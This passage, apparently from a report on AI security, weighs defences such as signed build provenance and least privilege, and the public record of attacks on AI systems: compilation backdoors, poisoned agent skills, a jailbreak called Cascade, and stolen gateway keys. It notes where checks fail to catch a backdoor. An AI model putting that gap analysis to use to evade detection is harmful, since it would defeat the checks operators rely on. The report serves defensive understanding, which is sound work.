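Provenance means keeping a signed record of every transformation, with the tool's version and settings and the hashes of the input and output files. This exposes a file swapped between two steps. If a transformation always gives the same output, a second team can repeat it and compare hashes, which would reveal a compiler altered on one machine. The comparison wouldn't help if both teams had downloaded the same malicious compiler. It also wouldn't reveal a backdoor that a legitimate compiler activates, because every entry in the record would be correct. Requiring repeatable builds also limits automatic tuning, which can choose different code each time it measures speed.

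Least privilege gives each component only the access it needs, which limits the damage even from undiscovered flaws. The inference server has no open internet access, the guardrail runs on a machine that no other customer uses, and the assistant can't send a message without approval. OWASP, a foundation that publishes software-security guidance, similarly recommends restricting agents' tools and credentials, tracking where inputs came from and monitoring what agents do in its round-up of cases from the second quarter of 2026. Least privilege requires dedicated hardware and employees' time, and it stops the agent from completing some tasks. It also doesn't prevent harm through permitted actions, such as a false statement in a draft that an employee approves.

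### What the incident records contain

ATLAS is MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *October 2021* release notes list a backdoor attack on models in mobile apps as a new case study. Its title matches the DeepPayload research, in which nobody attacked a real user. "Real-world" is therefore too strong a term when EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, describes ATLAS as including 57 real-world case studies.

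ATLAS now separates these cases. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions, ATT&CK, lists only techniques that real attackers have used. Even with its broader rule, ATLAS didn't include Rowhammer in mid-2025, according to *Securing AI Systems* (2025).

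Larger datasets have similar problems. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared 6,639 labelled incidents with OWASP's ranking of risks, which was based on a survey of about 29 practitioners. Agreement was weak, at about 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But 95% of the incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities, so most are reported flaws that may never have been exploited. The data were also too poor to estimate how often poisoning occurs, and its place in OWASP's ranking is based only on the survey.

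*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts 16,977 public models that a scanning service had flagged by January 2026. Such scanners also flag harmless files, so this isn't a count of attacks. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classifies 133 reported incidents of actual harm from 2019 to 2025. Unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures.

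The clearest attacks on AI systems are simpler than Cascade. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway within 36 hours, looking for databases of access keys to model providers. An ordinary software flaw could thus let them use expensive models without attacking the models themselves. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes ClawHavoc, a coordinated campaign early that year that targeted the supply of skills (add-ons for AI agents). None of these sources documents a real attack that combined a bit flip, a side channel or a compilation backdoor with another flaw.

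### Rare or unseen

Such attacks may be rare because attackers have easier options. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that a decade of research on adversarial robustness has so far shown little practical impact. The LiteLLM case fits this explanation, since stealing a key takes far less work than reconstructing a model from memory traffic.

The other explanation is that victims don't notice the attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites research that found attacks on machine-learning systems are much more common than many practitioners realise. A flipped bit disappears when the server reloads the model, and eavesdropping leaves no trace. If victims detected and reported only 1% of such attacks, 50 attacks would have a 60% chance of leaving no public record. Companies' silence affects the record of defences too. *AI Security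 Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that researchers can publish attacks, while companies have little reason to describe their protections, so deployed systems may be safer than the literature suggests.

A lack of reports is better evidence that an attack is rare for some attacks than for others. Malicious model files stay online until someone removes them, and large scans have found few, which is fair evidence that they are uncommon on public sites. Jailbreaks like Cascade are probably rare too, because attackers can get the same harmful text more easily elsewhere. For backdoors that appear only after compilation, a lack of reports is very weak evidence, because few companies compare their compiled models with the originals, and without that comparison a triggered error looks like any other mistake.
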